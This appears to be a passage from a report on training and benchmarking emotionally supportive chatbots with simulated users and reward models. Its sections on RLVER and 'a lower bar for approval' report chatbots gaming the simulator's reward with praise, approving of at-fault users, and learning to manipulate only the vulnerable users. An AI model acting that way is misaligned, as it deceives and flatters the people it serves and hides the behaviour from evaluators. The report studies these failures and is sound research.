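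These studies can't validate a benchmark, because they don't compare chatbots with different scores. A trial could do that by randomly assigning people to chatbots from different parts of a leaderboard and following them for some weeks. It would still rely mainly on users' reports, but they would report on their sleep, their moods and the people they had seen, rather than on a reply they had just read. In Ruth's case, it could also record whether she and Daniel were speaking and whether she was glad of it.

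Such a trial would need about 400 people per chatbot to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference in wellbeing of 0.2 standard deviations between users of two chatbots, and about 1,600 per chatbot for a difference of 0.1. Comparing two chatbots would show only whether that particular gap in benchmark scores corresponded to a difference in wellbeing. Even with six chatbots, the correlation between benchmark score and wellbeing would have to exceed 0.8 for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

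## Training a chatbot on the benchmark's simulated user

Developers can also use a simulated user's emotion score to train a chatbot. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that earned the most. In mathematics, a program can check the answer, so the reward is usually accurate. With a simulated user, the reward is a language model's estimate of how a fictional person feels. A chatbot can raise that estimate by supporting people better or by learning what that simulator rewards.

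A chatbot that learns habits that work only with its training simulator is overfitting. *LOGIGEN* (2026) gives an example from chatbots that use software tools. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user in training, with settings that kept its wording nearly the same each time. The chatbot's reward stayed high, but its performance got worse when GPT-4.1 played the user. A second chatbot, trained with more varied wording, earned lower rewards but eventually did better with GPT-4.1.

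### RLVER

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) turned SAGE into a training environment in *RLVER*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 500 support scenarios with DeepSeek-V3 as the simulated user. The reward was the final emotion score divided by 100. In the most successful version, the model had to write out its thoughts before each reply.

Training raised the chatbot's SAGE score from 13.3 to 79.2, about level with GPT-4o-Latest. The share of conversations that ended in failure fell from 76 to 9 percent, and the chatbot lost little of its ability in mathematics. The gain was much smaller on a second test, where the simulated users wanted everyday chat rather than support. The chatbot's score there rose from 37.8 to 62.1, compared with 80.9 for GPT-4o-Latest.

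DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing, so the score of 79.2 can't show how much of the gain was overfitting. Wang and colleagues call the reward "verifiable" because the simulator reaches it through set reasoning steps, but nobody checked it against a real person's feelings. They also argue that the model didn't exploit the reward by writing longer replies, but that rules out only one kind of exploitation. Praise became much more common during training, and DeepSeek-V3 scored it more and more favourably.

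Part of the gain seems to remain when a different model is used for testing. In Huang and colleagues' later tests, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, RLVER still scored about five times as high as the untrained model. In *Can You Break RLVER?* (2026), S K, Devarajan and colleagues tested both models with manipulative simulated users, who might demand unconditional approval. The trained model's final score was 0.963, compared with 0.761 for the untrained one, but it did no better on a measure of how well it tracked the user's emotions.

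Training with a stricter simulated user did not produce a better chatbot. Wang and colleagues tried a user that accepted 33 percent of the chatbot's support strategies, compared with 52 percent for the ordinary user. The resulting model scored 66.4 on SAGE. Even when tested with the stricter user, it scored 44.7, while the model trained with the ordinary user scored 59.6. This may be because a user who rarely accepts support gives a weak model too little to learn from.

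### A lower bar for approval

About a quarter of the simulated users in RLVER's training privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) retrained the same small model with the share of such users varied between 0 and 50 percent, using a Qwen model as the simulator. They then tested each version on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. Readers had judged the writer to be at fault in half of the posts.

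Before training, the model told 34 percent of the at-fault writers that they weren't in the wrong. After training without approval-seeking users, the figure was 34 to 36 percent, and each additional 10 percentage points of such users raised it by 3 to 4 points. The increase was only slightly smaller when writers ended their posts by asking to be told if they were wrong. Across the versions trained with 24.6 or 50 percent approval-seeking users, it averaged 11 points with that request and 13 points without it.

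The model could still tell writers who were at fault from those who were not about as well as before, but it approved of both groups more often, probably because it couldn't tell which users wanted approval. When Zhang and colleagues stated each user's goal during training, the model instead approved of nearly all the approval-seekers, whatever they had done. Williams and Carroll (2024) had found similar targeting in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Even when only 2 percent of their simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, models learned to manipulate those users and behave properly with the rest.

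The model learned the lowered bar in Chinese conversations with fictional users, but it carried over to English posts by real people, so the effect is not limited to one simulator. Transfer to new settings therefore does not show that a habit is good. EQ-Bench 3 did not detect the lowered bar, since the trained models' scores were unrelated to their share of approval-seekers.

### Credit for each reply

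EIBench is a training environment as well as a test. Zhu and colleagues used its training scenarios to develop CTC-GRPO, which builds on a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model holds eight conversations from the same scenario, with Qwen3-Max as the user, and learns from the differences between them:

1. Each conversation receives an outcome reward, which is its EIBench score between −1 and +1. Subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the conversation's advantage, A. Plain GRPO credits every reply in the conversation with A, including the bad ones.
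2. Each reply also receives a process reward, r. This is the fall in the user's negative emotion plus the rise in the relationship score, divided by 200.
3. Centring subtracts the conversation's average process reward from each reply's own. The result is multiplied by 15, to bring it to a similar size as A, and added to A:

credit = A + 15 × (r − average r)

Suppose the customer with the late refund starts with a negative emotion of 80 and a relationship score of 20, and the conversation lasts three turns. He ends at 74 and 26, which gives an outcome reward of 0.16 with the anchors used earlier. If the eight conversations average 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.2, A is (0.16 − 0.06) / 0.2 = 0.5.

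| Reply | Negative emotion | Relationship | Process reward | Minus the average (0.02) | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what went wrong | −4 | +4 | 0.04 | +0.02 | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 |
| Repeats the deadline | +5 | −3 | −0.04 | −0.06 | 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 |
| Offers to report the fault | −7 | +5 | 0.06 | +0.04 | 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 |

The three adjustments cancel out, so the total credit is still 1.5, or three times A. The model learns to avoid repeating the deadline even though the conversation overall went better than average. Without centring, the credits would be 1.1, −0.1 and 1.4, for a total of 2.4. The customer's improvement would count twice, once in the outcome and once in the process rewards, and training would barely discourage the bad reply.

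In Zhu and colleagues' tests, both parts of the method improved Qwen3-8B's EIBench score, which was +22.4 with the full method, +10.0 without centring and −4.9 without any process reward. One weakness is that the process reward covers only the customer's immediate reaction. If a question irritates the customer but uncovers the real problem two turns later, the later reply gets the credit instead of the question.

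### Results with other simulators and judges

Zhu and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and tested them in several ways. EIBench scores are again multiplied by 100.

| Test | 8B before | 8B after | 32B before | 32B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIBench, Qwen3-Max as user (training simulator) | −22.4 | +22.4 | +3.4 | +28.7 |
| EIBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro as user (unseen) | −23.7 | +16.6 | +5.8 | +18.9 |
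| SAGE | 16.3 | 28.7 | 27.5 | 39.6 |
| EQ-Bench 3, rubric | 73.5 | 80.1 | 74.3 | 84.5 |
| EQ-Bench 3, Elo | 745 | 901 | 948 | 1150 |

With the training simulator, the 32B model beat every closed model on the leaderboard, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. On EQ-Bench 3, it ranked 6th by rubric score but only 20th by Elo. The Elo rank is probably the better guide because the rubric doesn't distinguish well between strong models.

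These results suggest that the models learned a real skill. A trick that worked only on Qwen3-Max would not have raised scores with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the user, or on SAGE, which has a different simulator and its own scenarios. EQ-Bench 3 differs even more from the training setup, because Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge and most of the user's messages are prewritten. However, the untrained models' EQ-Bench scores came from the benchmark's public repository, so part of the gain there could come from differences in how the tests were run.

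The same table contains evidence of overfitting. The 8B model kept 90 percent of its EIBench gain when DeepSeek-V4-Pro played the user (40.3 of 44.8 points), but the 32B model kept only about half (13.1 of 25.3). The 32B model's score of 18.9 would place it eighth among the 15 models on the leaderboard for that simulator. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored slightly higher with DeepSeek-V4-Pro than with Qwen3-Max, so the smaller gains weren't simply the result of a harsher user.

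The 8B model's score dropped most between simulators in Support and Charm, by 9.1 and 8.2 points. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these scenes depend more on subjective judgments of warmth, whereas Repair and Defense call for concrete behaviour such as admitting a mistake. The trained 8B model scored +0.2 on Defense, better than every model on the leaderboard, but some of that improvement could come from giving in, which the scoring doesn't penalise.

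A lower rank on EQ-Bench 3 is weaker evidence of overfitting. The model had practised thousands of EIBench conversations but none of EQ-Bench's tasks, which include analysing a transcript. Training usually improves performance less on unpractised tasks, even if everything the model learned was sound. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern after training Qwen3-32B on EMPA's simulated users. The model's EMPA score rose by 15.3 points, but its scores on EmoBench and EQ-Bench rose by only 1.7 each.

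Simulators and judges may share preferences that people don't, so even a gain that appeared in full on every test might not mean that people would find the chatbot better. For example, the trained 8B model's replies became shorter towards the end of a conversation, while the untrained model's kept growing. People may well prefer the shorter replies, but the simulator is also instructed to penalise long-winded ones.

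### Controls that separate skill from taste

Testing a chatbot with simulators it wasn't trained on can expose habits that suit only the training simulator. Zhu and colleagues ran this control on EIBench with one new simulator, and other researchers have used more. The method in *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) improved results with all six simulators tested, and *MIMESIS* (2026) compared training simulators by how well the chatbots trained on them did with nine unseen simulators. New simulators should also differ in behaviour. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), chatbots trained with users who volunteered everything lost about 11 percentage points when users left details out.

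Human raters are needed to detect preferences that all the models share. Zhu and colleagues' human comparison covered only the 15 models on the leaderboard, not the models they trained. Wei, Jiang and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-8B with RLVER's method and had people rate its conversations (*Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue*, 2026). Three annotators, who didn't know which model was which, gave the trained model an average of 3.0 out of 4 for support, compared with 2.3 for the untrained model. This is good evidence of some real improvement, but the annotators read the conversations rather than taking part in them, and a happier simulated user may have made the chatbot's replies look better.

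A developer could test whether a model has learned something general by holding out a type of scene, for instance by training on Support, Repair and Charm and testing on Defense. Zhu and colleagues kept the test scenarios separate but trained on all four types. Wei and colleagues came closer, because they trained only on support conversations and then ran EIBench. With RLVER's method, the score rose from −21.4 to −2.6 on Defense and from −35.9 to −14.7 on Repair, but fell from 14.6 to 12.8 on Charm. Overfitting to DeepSeek-V3 does not easily explain the gains on Defense and Repair, because the chatbot had not trained on those types of scene and a different model played the user in the test.

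Wei and colleagues trained another model with simulated users who varied more in how readily they confided and trusted. Its SAGE score rose by almost 16 points but its EIBench score fell from −22.4 to −40.6, so whether the training seemed to help depended on which benchmark a developer checked. The annotators rated the model 2.7, above the untrained model, so in this case their ratings were consistent with the SAGE result.

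The two controls missing for CTC-GRPO would be feasible to run. Each model in EIBench's human comparison took part in at least 450 pairings, so adding both trained models would take roughly 900 more. Training the 8B model took about 29 hours on eight graphics processors, so four more runs, each leaving out a different type of scene, would take about five days.
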